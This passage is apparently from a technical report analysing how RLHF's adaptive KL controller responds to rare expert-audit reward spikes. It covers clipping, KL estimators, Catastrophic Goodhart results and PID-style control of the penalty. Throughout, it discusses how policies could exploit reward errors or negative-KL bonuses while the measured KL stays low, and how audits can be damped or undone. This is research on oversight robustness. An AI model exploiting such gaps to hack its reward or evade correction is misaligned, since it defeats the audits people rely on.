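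verl adds a second limit for negative advantages. If other updates have more than tripled a token's probability within the batch, the gradient from a negative advantage on that token becomes zero. The purpose is to prevent huge losses, but in this unusual case it would also switch off an expert's correction just when the policy was moving quickly towards the flaw.

### Gradient clipping and the optimiser

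Gradient-norm clipping scales down the gradient over all the model's weights if its length exceeds a limit. A whitened spike may not trigger it, because the squares of 256 whitened values always add up to 256. If each output's gradient has a similar length and points in an unrelated direction, the total gradient is about as long as in any other batch. But the spike, with a whitened value of about 15.8, contributes 249 of the 256, or 97%, so the policy takes a step of ordinary length almost entirely in response to one output.

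Without whitening, the gradient in this batch would be about 6.3 times its usual length. If the usual length equals the clipping threshold, gradient clipping divides the whole gradient by about 6.3, the same factor as whitening. Clipping also shrinks the gradient from a KL penalty in the loss, which whitening does not affect.

Adam then spreads the policy's movement over time because it updates the policy with a moving average of gradients. With TRL's default setting, each new gradient enters that average with a weight of 10%, and that weight then shrinks by 10% per step. If the ratio clip removes the spike's gradient after the first of the batch's four steps and Adam's scaling stays constant, 34% of the movement due to that gradient happens within the batch. The other 66% happens in later batches, whose rewards may be unrelated to the flaw.

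### The one-batch delay

The program measures the KL on outputs the policy generated before training on them. If the spike arrives in batch 40, that batch's KL is the same whether the expert's score is 100, −100 or missing. The reading for batch 41 is the first that can reflect the spike, but it excludes any resulting policy change that Adam has not yet applied. A β based on that reading takes effect in batch 42.

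The KL penalty responds one batch before the controller does, because a larger drift in batch 41 increases the penalty even if β is unchanged. Hugging Face points to this effect in its comparison of optimisers, where PyTorch's Adam moved the average log-probability 1.7 times as far. That would make the KL penalty 1.7 times as large in the next reward calculation.

While training on a batch, Hugging Face's TRL logs the approximate KL between consecutive policies, the average ratio, and the fraction of clipped updates. Someone watching these figures could notice an unusually large update during batch 40. The adaptive controller does not use them, so it cannot respond until the policy generates new outputs.

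## How much of a rare correction shows up in the measured KL?

In the batch after a spike, the expert's correction affects the controller only by changing what the policy writes. KL divergence depends on how much probability has moved and how likely the outputs are under the reference policy, not on how good or harmful they are. Removing dangerous medical advice therefore raises KL by the same amount as removing a spelling mistake, if the reference policy produces both equally often. Figures without a named source are again calculations.

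### The cost of moving probability

Suppose the correction concerns one kind of output, such as answers that cite an invented source. The reference policy produces this flaw with probability q and the trained policy with probability p. If the two policies are otherwise the same, the divergence is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For a flaw that the reference produces 0.1% of the time, this gives:

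| How often the policy produces it | KL in nats | Share of a 6-nat target |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 6% |
| 30% | 1.46 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.76 | 46% |

Removing the flaw altogether adds 0.001 nats to the measured KL. With the default settings of TRL 0.11.4, that increase changes β by about 0.0002%, which is negligible. Letting the flaw grow to ten times its original rate changes β by 0.003%, which is also negligible.

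Removing an output that the reference model produces with probability q adds −ln(1 − q) nats to the KL, which is close to q when q is small. The reference would have to produce the output 70% of the time for its removal to add 1.2 nats, the amount that takes the controller's error from zero to its upper limit. Encouraging a rare output raises the KL much more. If an expert finds an excellent answer that the reference gives once in a thousand samples, and training raises its rate to 50%, the KL rises by 2.76 nats and the controller raises β at the maximum rate.

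These calculations assume that the correction changes only the output it targets. But a language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, and one spike can supply nearly all of a batch's gradient, so the step may change many unrelated outputs too. If the measured KL jumps after a negative spike on a rare output, most of the jump must come from changes to those unrelated outputs.

KL is still a useful measure of overall drift. Lambert's *Regularization* describes a 2026 experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence from the original model, measured in the opposite direction on the new task's prompts, closely predicted how much the model forgot about its earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). Forgetting affects many outputs at once, whereas an expert's correction may concern one in a thousand.

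### Removing a flaw the policy has learned

The effect is larger if training has already made the flaw common. Suppose the policy has reached its target of 6 nats and now produces the flaw 30% of the time. According to the table, the flaw accounts for 1.46 of those nats. If flawed and sound answers have otherwise drifted equally far from the reference, removing the flaw lowers the KL to 4.54 nats. The relative error is then −0.24, which the clip limits to −0.2, and the controller starts to lower β at its maximum rate. It would respond the same way if the KL had fallen by this much for any other reason.

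But a successful correction can also raise the KL. Suppose the flaw is one fixed text, such as a stock refusal, that the reference writes 0.1% of the time and the policy 30% of the time. Because it is a single text, it affects the KL only through how often each model writes it. If the total KL is 6 nats, the KL computed on the other outputs alone must be 6.5 nats. Once the policy stops writing the stock text, only those outputs remain, so the KL rises to 6.5 and the controller raises β even though the correction worked.

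### Noise in the reading

The KL reading averages the log-ratios of a single batch, so sampling noise can hide these small effects.

If the log-ratios of single responses have a standard deviation of s nats, their average over B responses has a standard error of s/√B. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) report results in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that allow a rough estimate of s. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one continuation per prompt, the plain estimate of the KL was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. If 0.16 describes an average over all 512 prompts, as it appears to, the standard deviation for a single response is about 3.6 nats. This is close to the 3.7 nats expected at this KL if the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, since their variance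 must then be twice their mean.

Training batches also contain different prompts each time, so the table assumes a slightly larger spread of 4 nats.

| Batch size | Standard error in nats | Share of a 6-nat target |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.35 | 5.9% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4.2% |
| 512 | 0.18 | 2.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 2.1% |

Noise of this size does little harm to the controller. It rarely reaches the 20% limit, and its effects on β mostly cancel because it is as likely to be positive as negative. With a batch of 256, the 1.46 nats from the learned flaw would also stand out from the noise, at nearly six standard errors.

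Sampling noise in the measured KL hides small corrections. The rise to 1% adds 0.014 nats, about one-eighteenth of the standard error at that batch size. Distinguishing it from noise at two standard errors would take more than 300,000 outputs from a fixed policy. Detecting the 0.001 nats from a complete removal would take 64 million, while the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues used two million in total.

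If the policy still produces the corrected output 0.1% of the time, 77% of batches of 256 won't contain it. Once the policy has stopped producing it, the correction shows up only as an increase of about 0.1% in the probability of every other output, which adds 0.001 to each log-ratio.

### Negative readings

The measured KL is negative if the batch contains enough responses to which the policy assigns a lower probability than the reference does. This happens mostly when the true KL is close to zero. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, where the log-ratio of a single sample has a standard deviation 20 times the true KL. At that ratio, about one in five batches of 256 samples would have a negative average. Negative readings are harmless at the start of a run, because the controller is already lowering β at its maximum rate.

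At a true KL of 6 nats, a negative average would be 24 standard errors from the truth, so chance doesn't explain a reading that stays negative late in a run. The usual cause is that the program sampled the text from different probabilities than the ones it uses to calculate the KL.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists two generation settings that can make the measured KL negative. Top-k sampling lets the generator choose only among the k most likely tokens. If the policy spreads its probability more evenly than the reference, those tokens can have a lower probability under the policy, yet the generator keeps choosing them. A minimum length prevents the policy from stopping early. Suppose the reference gives stopping a probability of 1% and the policy learns to give it 99%. The generator must then pick from the other tokens, which have a combined probability of 1% under the policy and 99%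 under the reference. Each forced token has a log-ratio of about ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.6 nats, so ten forced tokens contribute −46. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, adds padding as a cause, since the policy can learn to give very low probabilities to the padding tokens after a short answer.

Exploiting such an error increases the policy's reward. With β = 0.2, a log-ratio of −46 turns the penalty into a bonus of 9.2. Hugging Face warns that the policy can learn to collect this bonus much more easily than it learns the task, and recommends turning off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling (which also limits the choice of tokens) and the minimum length.

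An adaptive controller makes the problem worse. A negative reading is always more than 20% below a positive target, so β falls at the maximum rate for as long as the reading stays negative. With the defaults of TRL 0.11.4, β halves every 270 batches. The bonus shrinks with β, and this might eventually let the reading recover, but the penalty on real drift shrinks by the same factor.

In another forum post, *Unstable PPO training*, a user reports a TRL warning about a KL of −5,529.82. The clip keeps this reading from lowering β any faster than a slightly negative one would. The warning includes a suggestion to check the generation settings and a note that negative KL can precede a failed run.

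### Other ways to estimate the KL

Schulman's note compares the plain log-ratio, which he calls k1, with two alternatives. Here, r is the reference model's probability for a sampled output divided by the policy's. The biases and standard deviations below are relative to the true KL for each of his two pairs of normal distributions.

| Estimator | Formula | Spread at KL 0.005 | Spread at KL 0.5 | Bias at KL 0.5 |
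|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| k2 | (ln r)²/2 | 1.42 | 1.73 | 25% |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 1.42 | 1.7 | 0 |

k2 and k3 are never negative, and both are far less noisy than k1 when the policies are close. RLHF targets can be much larger than 0.5 nats, though. If whole responses have an average log-ratio of 6 and a spread of 4, k2 averages (36 + 16)/2 = 26. A controller with a target of 6 would treat that policy as having drifted more than four times too far. Computing k2 for each token and adding up the results reduces the bias, because the drift at any one token is usually small.

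k3 is unbiased in theory but can be very noisy on whole responses. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, it gave 6.28 ± 2.54 where k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16. They traced the noise to outputs that the original model found likely and the fine-tuned one did not, often negative reviews. They attributed the low average to numerical instability.

An expert's correction creates outputs of this type. Suppose training cuts the flaw from 0.1% of outputs to 0.001%. The true KL is about 0.001 nats. Under k1, it appears as a tiny increase in nearly every output's value. Under k3, almost all of it comes from the flawed output, which has r = 100 and a value of 94. Nearly every batch of 256 therefore shows no change. In about one batch in 400, the flaw reappears and raises the reading by 0.37 nats. The jump is this large because the policy has almost stopped making the mistake, and the controller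 responds by raising β slightly. Computing k3 token by token can prevent the jump. If the hundredfold reduction is spread evenly over 24 tokens, their k3 values add up to 0.47 instead of 94, but if it falls on one token, the jump remains.

The choice of estimator also affects training if the program uses the same estimate in the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that putting k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient but putting k3 there does not, and their runs with k3 in the reward collapsed. In verl, the controller adjusts only a penalty inside the reward, so k1 is the safer choice.

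Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which computes the exact KL between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text and adds up the results. In their experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The estimate can't be negative, even with the wrong generation settings, so negative readings could not drive β down. Amini and colleagues also claim a proof that its variance never exceeds that of k1. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, dispute this with a counterexample, although simple estimators of this family did reduce the variance in all the configurations they tested for losses and divergences. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) saves computation by treating only the k most likely tokens exactly and sampling from the rest.

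None of this makes a small correction visible, because the underlying divergence is too small. Even with the improvement that Amini and colleagues measured, detecting the rise to 1% would take about 150,000 outputs.

### Very large rewards at almost no KL

Rare outputs can be a way to exploit errors in the reward, as well as a target for correction. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a small KL limits how much a policy can gain from the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

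They prove that if the reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL from the reference policy arbitrarily small. The language-model version also requires that each generated token is added to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, which is how RLHF usually works. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of quality.

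The proof uses a high threshold t and a new policy that gives more total probability than the reference policy to outputs with rewards above t. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy and 1/t^0.8 under the new one. The last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL if the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL in nats | Gain in average reward | Largest gain with a bell curve |
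|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 0.012 | 9.5 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0005 | 24 | 0.03 |

As t rises, the gain keeps growing while the KL shrinks. In the last row, the policy gains 24 points with half the KL needed to remove a one-in-a-thousand flaw. If true quality is light-tailed, it can't rise with the reward, because Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL approaches zero. The bell-curve column shows the same limit.

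In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outputs whose probability has risen by a large factor. For the last row, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 19 nats. Switching to Rényi divergence would not help with removals, though, since removing the one-in-a-thousand flaw still produces a divergence of 0.001 nats.

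Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, and the smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences did too. Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

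Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling rewards. Writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL by 13.35 nats. That KL increase is almost a thousand times the increase from raising the invented-source flaw to 1%, because this exact sequence has a log-probability of −1,340 under Llama. KL can therefore reveal a rare output if that output is close to impossible under the reference model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and they do not rule out heavy tails in other or future reward models.

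The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during ordinary training with a penalty. They worry more about methods that hold the KL at a target, such as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues. They argue that with the KL fixed, a policy can get more reward by making rare cheats more extreme, and can offset the KL this adds by letting the quality of its other outputs fall. This is their judgement based on a toy model, not a theorem.

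A measured KL at or below the target is therefore weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting its reward. In the middle row of the table, the cheating policy has a KL of only 0.012 nats. With a 6-nat target, a controller that uses only the KL would lower β, leaving the policy freer to pursue the faulty reward.

Audit spikes do not by themselves create this danger, even though they make the rewards in a batch look heavy-tailed. The theorem concerns the average reward of each text, and a policy can't choose which texts are audited. With unbiased audits, the proxy's error cancels in expectation, unless clipping or whitening distorts the correction first. But audits rarely find the cheat. At a 1% audit rate, an expert would see the cheat in the middle row about once in every 160,000 outputs. If the policy then stopped cheating, the average proxy reward would fall by 9.5 and the KL by 0.012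 nats.

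## How does the coefficient move in the batches after a spike?

If a spike changes the policy enough to raise the measured KL above its target, the coefficient β grows until the KL returns to the target. β is then at its highest, and the oversized penalty pushes the KL below the target, at which point β starts to fall. A spike that lowers the KL below the target has the opposite effect, with β falling until the KL returns to the target and rising once the KL overshoots it. Experiments with similar controllers in simulated robotics show swings like this. The figures for β in this section come from a simple model with assumed parameters, not from training runs.

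### Why the controller remembers old errors

Ziegler and colleagues called their controller proportional, but in control engineering a proportional controller sets its output from the present error alone. For β that would mean

ln β_t = ln β₀ + K·e_t

With K = 0.1 and errors clipped at 0.2, such a controller could never move β more than about 2% from its starting value. The actual rule adds about K·e to ln β after every batch, so after n batches

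ln β_n ≈ ln β₀ + K(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n)

The controller's action is integral, so an error from 500 batches ago affects the current coefficient as much as the latest error does. "Proportional" refers only to the size of each step.

An integral controller can hold its output at any value with no error, whereas a proportional controller needs a lasting error to keep its output away from the starting value. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *EntroPIC* for a controller that reweights good and bad samples to keep a language model's entropy (the randomness of its word choices) at a target. When the samples come from an older copy of the policy, proportional control leaves a permanent gap between the entropy and its target, and adding an integral term closes it. With fresh samples, proportional control is enough in their setting.

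The drawback is that old errors keep acting on β until errors of the opposite sign have cancelled them.

### Oscillation in constrained reinforcement learning

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied this problem with simulated robots that earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. Training has to keep the average cost per episode, J, below a limit, d. The standard method multiplies the cost by a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates it after each round:

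λ_new = max(0, λ_old + K_I(J − d))

λ does for the cost what β does for the KL. It changes by addition instead of multiplication and can reach zero, but like ln β it is a running sum of past errors.

Stooke and colleagues argue that this update tends to oscillate. The policy's parameters respond to λ, while λ grows at a rate set by the violation J − d. Combining the two equations gives the equation of a weight on a spring, a result they take from Platt and Barr (1988). The restoring force grows with K_I, but K_I does not appear in the damping, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. During the oscillation, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit, not when the cost peaks. Their runs with a four-legged robot showed this lag.

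They replace the update with one that has three terms, known as PID control (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P(J − d) + K_I × (sum of past errors) + K_D × (recent rise in J))

The proportional term shrinks as soon as the cost falls, well before the cost reaches the limit. This adds damping in the spring equation. The derivative term responds only when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability, and they smooth both terms because the cost estimates are noisy.

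"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tests its controller with PPO on four tasks from Safety Gym, a safe reinforcement learning benchmark. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, an integral gain of K_I = 0.01 alone made costs oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding a proportional gain of K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. In a harder navigation task with a limit of 50, K_P = 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise whenever K_I was above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Adding the proportional term also reduced total violations over training in all four tasks for K_I below 0.1, averaged over four runs per setting. In the button task, adding a derivative term removed the overshoot that remained with the integral and proportional terms.

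Raising K_I alone also shrank the cost oscillations, but it lowered reward. With K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from round to round and the robot learned less. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could learn from every round.

Other results give stronger evidence that integral control overshoots than that a proportional term reliably fixes it. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers in which at most 30% of each layer could stay active. With integral control alone, layers ended 5.2 to 27.8 percentage points below that limit because the multipliers had grown too large. With a proportional term added, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. In a second task, the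 proportional term amplified measurement noise and made the multipliers unstable until the researchers smoothed the measurements.

In comparisons on robot tasks, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. On one task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a worse 99th percentile (83 against 64). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, agree that integral control lags and oscillates, and add that PID is very sensitive to its gains. Their alternative estimates the disturbance directly and, by their own measurements, cuts violations by up to 74%.

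*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that adding the proportional term is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, an older method that also penalises the squared violation, and so inherits its convergence guarantees. These guarantees don't extend to PPO, because the equivalence requires a single gradient step on the model for each update of the multiplier, and TRL's PPO trainer takes four per batch.

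None of these experiments used a KL controller, but Lambert places the PID work in the same line of development. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used PID to set β itself in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

### A model of the loop

Let x = ln(KL/T), which is zero at the target, and let u = ln(β/β*), where β* is the resting value, the β at which the KL would settle at T. The model has two equations, in which a prime means the change per batch:

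x′ = −(x + ηu)/τ

u′ = K·x

The first describes the policy. If β stays constant, the KL moves towards the level that this β allows and covers 63% of the distance in τ batches. The sensitivity η measures how strongly that level depends on β: a 1% increase in β lowers it by about η%. The second equation is the controller near the target, where the relative error is close to x. Substituting one into the other gives

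x″ + x′/τ + (Kη/τ)x = 0

The loop behaves like a damped weight on a spring, with a damping ratio of 1/(2√(Kητ)). It oscillates when that ratio is below 1, or equivalently when 4Kητ > 1.

The calculations below use η = 2 and a guessed value of τ = 50. The choice of η fits the case where rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy's KL is then σ²/(2β²), so doubling β cuts the KL to a quarter. In the earlier example with two outputs, however, η is only about 1.2 at 0.368 nats.

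| Gain K | Where it occurs | Damping ratio | Period in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | original 2019 setting, RL4LMs | 0.16 | 101 |
| 0.0256 | early TRL, batches of 256 | 0.31 | 207 |
| 0.0128 | TRL 0.11.4, batches of 128 | 0.44 | 310 |
| 0.0025 | batches of 256 with a horizon of 102,400 | 1 | no oscillation |

The conclusion that the loop oscillates doesn't depend much on the guess. With η = 2, the loop oscillates for any τ above 1.25 batches when K = 0.1, and above about 10 batches when K = 0.0128. In all three oscillating cases, the swings take about 70 batches to halve, because their decay rate depends only on τ. A lower gain makes each swing take longer, so fewer occur before they fade.

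Each reading sets β one batch later, and this delay slightly weakens the damping. At K = 0.1, the swings shrink to 37% of their size in about 124 batches, rather than the 100 it would take without the delay. With the delay, the swings would grow if K were above 1/η, which is 0.5 here. The clip would eventually stop the growth, but β would keep swinging. At a horizon of 10,000, K exceeds 0.5 only if a batch has more than 5,000 outputs.

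The model also helps explain an apparent conflict in the experiments. Stooke and colleagues saw smaller oscillations in cost as they raised the integral gain. *Ctrl-A* (2026), which uses an integral controller to adjust data augmentation during training, reports the opposite for its measured quantity. A gain of 0.25 responded slowly, and a gain of 4 produced pronounced oscillations, which the paper attributes to random fluctuations. In the model, if a lasting change in the rewards would double the KL from 6 to 12 nats at constant β, the KL peaks at about 8 nats with K = 0.0256 and at only 7.1 with K = 0.1. β ends up 41% higher in both cases, but it first climbs by about 60% with the lower gain and 74% with the higher one. A higher gain therefore keeps the KL closer to the target but causes larger swings in β. If the readings are noisy or the policy responds with a delay, those swings can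 also show up in the controlled quantity.

### Two spikes, batch by batch

Many corrections barely move the KL, so they don't trigger this change in the coefficient. The spikes that do trigger it change many outputs, make a rare answer more likely, or remove a flaw that the policy had learned to produce often.

In the table, one spike suddenly raises the KL from 6 to 9 nats and another lowers it from 6 to 4. The logs of 9/6 and 4/6 are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the two cases are symmetric in the model. The gain is 0.1, x is clipped at ±0.2 to imitate the real rule, and the calculation ignores the one-batch delay. The two β columns show its distance from the resting value.

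| Batches after the spike | KL, upward spike | β, upward spike | KL, downward spike | β, downward spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0% | 4.0 | 0% |
| 27 | 6.0 | +54% | 6.0 | −35% |
| 50 | 4.8 | +12% | 7.5 | −10% |
| 78 | 6.0 | −23% | 6.0 | +30% |
| 101 | 6.9 | −6% | 5.3 | +7% |
| 129 | 6.0 | +17% | 6.0 | −15% |

After the upward spike, β rises at its maximum rate for about 16 batches, then more slowly as the KL approaches the target. When the KL reaches the target at batch 27, β is 54% above its resting value. If β stayed at that level, the KL would settle at about 2.5 nats. The KL therefore keeps falling, to 4.8 nats at batch 50, while β decreases. β passes its resting value soon afterwards and falls to 23% below it because the KL is still under the target.

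With a constant β, the KL would fall from 9 nats to 7.6 by batch 27 and to 7.0 by batch 50, and it would never go below 6. So the controller brings the KL back sooner, but it also makes the policy stay closer to the reference than intended for a period.

The clip reduces the overshoot, so β peaks 54% above its resting value instead of 67%. For large errors it acts like a lower gain, which improves damping in this loop. Lowering the gain itself helps more. With K = 0.0256, β peaks only 20% above its resting value, at batch 48, and the KL reaches its minimum of 5.2 nats around batch 89.

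The downward spike is more worrying for an audit. Suppose the KL fell because the expert's correction removed a flaw the policy had learned. Over the next 27 batches, β falls by 35%, which gives the rewards 54% more weight relative to the penalty. In most of those batches (88% in the earlier example of random audits), every flawed output still gets the full proxy reward. If the correction was incomplete, the controller makes the flaw easier to relearn just after the expert objected to it. By batch 78, β is 30% above its resting value, which slows the policy again, but the policy may have relearned part of the flaw by then.

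### Errors have to cancel

The formula for ln β_n implies, without any assumptions about η or τ, that if β returns to an earlier value, the clipped errors in between must add up to about zero. The positive errors from batches with KL above the target are therefore offset by negative errors from batches below it.

Ten batches at 7.2 nats or more add 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the sum of clipped errors. Cancelling that takes ten batches at 4.8 nats or less, or forty at 5.7 nats. In the table, the errors up to batch 27 add up to about 4.3, equivalent to 22 batches at the clip limit. The undershoot cancels this total. With a constant β, there is no total to cancel, so the KL can drift back to its old level without falling below it.

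The controller updates β using the clipped error, so the average KL need not equal the target. The clipped errors from a batch at 60 nats and one at 4.8 nats cancel, although the two batches average about 32 nats. Their effects on β don't quite cancel, because a 2% rise followed by a 2% fall multiplies β by 0.9996. After a hundred of each, β would be about 4% lower.

A spike can also change β's resting value, for example by removing a source of reward that was pushing the policy away from the reference. β then settles at the new value, and the errors add up to ln(β_new/β_old)/K. If the resting value falls by 10% and K = 0.1, the sum is −1.05, which takes about five batches at the lower clip to reach.

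### The pull on all the other outputs

β is a single number, so a rise caused by one audited output strengthens the penalty on every output in the following batches. A summary that nobody disputed gets pulled towards the reference as strongly, for the same log-ratio, as the text that caused the jump in KL.

The penalty can also work against the correction. Suppose the expert rewarded an excellent answer, one specific text that the reference model generates 0.1% of the time, and training has raised its probability to 50%. Its log-ratio is ln(500) = 6.2, so the penalty is 1.24 at β = 0.2 and 1.92 when β is 54% higher. The larger penalty pushes the policy harder away from the good answer, which receives the expert's reward only when another audit happens to select it.

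A flawed text that the reference also writes 0.1% of the time, but that the correction has cut to 0.001% in the policy, has a log-ratio of −4.6. The policy receives a bonus of 0.92 for writing it at β = 0.2, and 1.42 after β rises. This rarely matters, because at that rate the text appears only once in about 390 batches of 256. At a rate of 0.05%, it would appear in roughly one batch in eight, but the bonus would be only 0.14 at β = 0.2 and 0.21 after the rise.

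The stronger penalty helps correct a flaw that training itself created. If the reference writes a stock refusal 0.1% of the time and the policy still writes it 5% of the time, the log-ratio is +3.9, and a higher β pushes the refusal's frequency down further. The penalty depends on how often the policy and the reference write the text, not on what the expert thought of it.

### When the next spike comes too early

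In the model, swings take about 70 batches to halve, but audited flaws in the running example arrive about once every eight batches. The loop would therefore never settle between flaws, and a spike's effect would depend on when it arrived.

If the spike that raised the KL to 9 nats repeats at batch 27, when the KL is back at 6 but β is still 54% above its resting value, β keeps rising until it is 94% above that value. If the spike repeats at batch 78 instead, β is 23% below its resting value, and for the first few batches the penalty is too weak to lower the KL. The KL takes about 28 batches to fall back to 7.3 nats, compared with 16 after the original spike.

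A steady stream of smaller spikes in the same direction shifts β for as long as the spikes continue. If each spike changes x by a and there are r spikes per batch, the average of x stays at zero and u settles around raτ/η. With one spike every eight batches, β stays roughly 17% above its old resting value if each spike raises the KL by about 5%, and about 14% below if each lowers it by the same proportion. The average KL is on target in both cases, so the KL curve alone would not show the shift.

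Spikes in both directions leave β's average alone but make it wander. If they arrive at random and are equally likely to raise or lower x by a, the long-run variances follow from requiring that the averages of x², xu and u² stop changing:

Var(x) = ra²τ/2

Var(u) = (Kτ/η) × Var(x)

The gain K does not appear in the formula for x, so the KL would fluctuate just as much with a constant β. The controller adds fluctuations in β. With one 10% spike every eight batches, the standard deviation of the KL is about 18% of the target for any gain. The standard deviation of β is about 28% with K = 0.1, 14% with K = 0.0256 and 10% with K = 0.0128. The clip, which these formulas leave out, would make the swings in β somewhat smaller.

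If the audits succeed, the flaw becomes rare and the spikes stop. A β that had settled 17% higher to offset the spikes is then too high for the remaining rewards. With K = 0.1, the KL dips to about 5.5 nats about 23 batches later, and another round of swings begins without a new audit.

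## Does a fixed KL target damp or amplify the correction once training settles?

A fixed KL target can either damp or amplify a correction. Once β's swings have died out or averaged out, the KL stays at the target even if the rewards change. If a correction would raise the KL, β rises and weakens the correction. If it would lower the KL, β falls and the policy optimises more strongly for everything the proxy still rewards. Figures without a named source are calculations for an idealised policy that has fully adapted to its rewards.

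### β as a price

With a fixed β, the KL ends up wherever the penalised reward is highest. With a controller that keeps the KL at T, the long-run problem is different:

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to KL(π, ρ) = T

Mroueh (2024) states RLHF this way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, with T as an upper limit on the KL. The solution is still ρ · exp(r/β)/Z, as with a fixed β, but β is now whatever value brings the KL to T. That makes β a Lagrange multiplier, like the weight on cost in the robot experiments.

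Dymetman shows that for any bounded reward, 1/β is the slope of the KL against the average reward. β is therefore also the rate at which the average reward rises with KL. At β = 0.289, raising the target from 6 to 6.1 nats would raise the average reward by about 0.029. A controller changes this rate to hold the KL at its target, whereas a fixed β lets the KL vary.

The same idea appears elsewhere in reinforcement learning. The algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adjusts the weight on a policy's randomness to hold its average entropy at a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes that weight as the Lagrange multiplier of the entropy constraint. *V-MPO* (2019) limits the KL from the previous policy and calculates the multiplier directly, by minimising a function of it. For a limit on the KL from the reference policy, that function is

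g(β) = βT + β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)]

where E_ρ is an average over the reference policy's outputs. The β that minimises g is the settled β, and the minimum itself is the settled policy's average reward. The adaptive controller approaches the same β by reacting to KL readings.

### The scale of the rewards drops out

Suppose a run has settled at some β, and then every reward is multiplied by c > 0. If β is also multiplied by c, r/β doesn't change, so the optimal policy is the same and its KL is still at the target T. No other β gives this KL, because the derivative of the KL with respect to 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the reward under the policy, which is positive unless all outputs earn the same reward. The controller therefore has to settle at cβ, with the policy unchanged.

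The earlier two-output example had a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and a target of 0.368 nats led to β = 0.455 and a policy that picks A 90% of the time. Suppose an expert decides that A is only 0.1 better than B. If β stayed fixed at 0.455, the policy would pick A 55% of the time. With the controller, β falls to 0.0455 and the policy still picks A 90% of the time. If the expert decides instead that B is 0.1 better, the policy picks B 90% of the time. The settled policy therefore depends on which output the expert judges better, but not on how much better.

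Some researchers want this property. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) recommends KL limits over reward weights for balancing several goals, because the limits don't depend on the scale of the rewards. *SPO* (2024) reports that a hard KL limit was far easier to choose than a penalty weight, and that one value worked in every environment tested. But the 2020 method gives each goal its own KL limit, which determines how much that goal can influence the policy. The RLHF controller has one KL target for the total reward, so the more KL the proxy takes up, the less is left for the correction.

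### How far a feature moves

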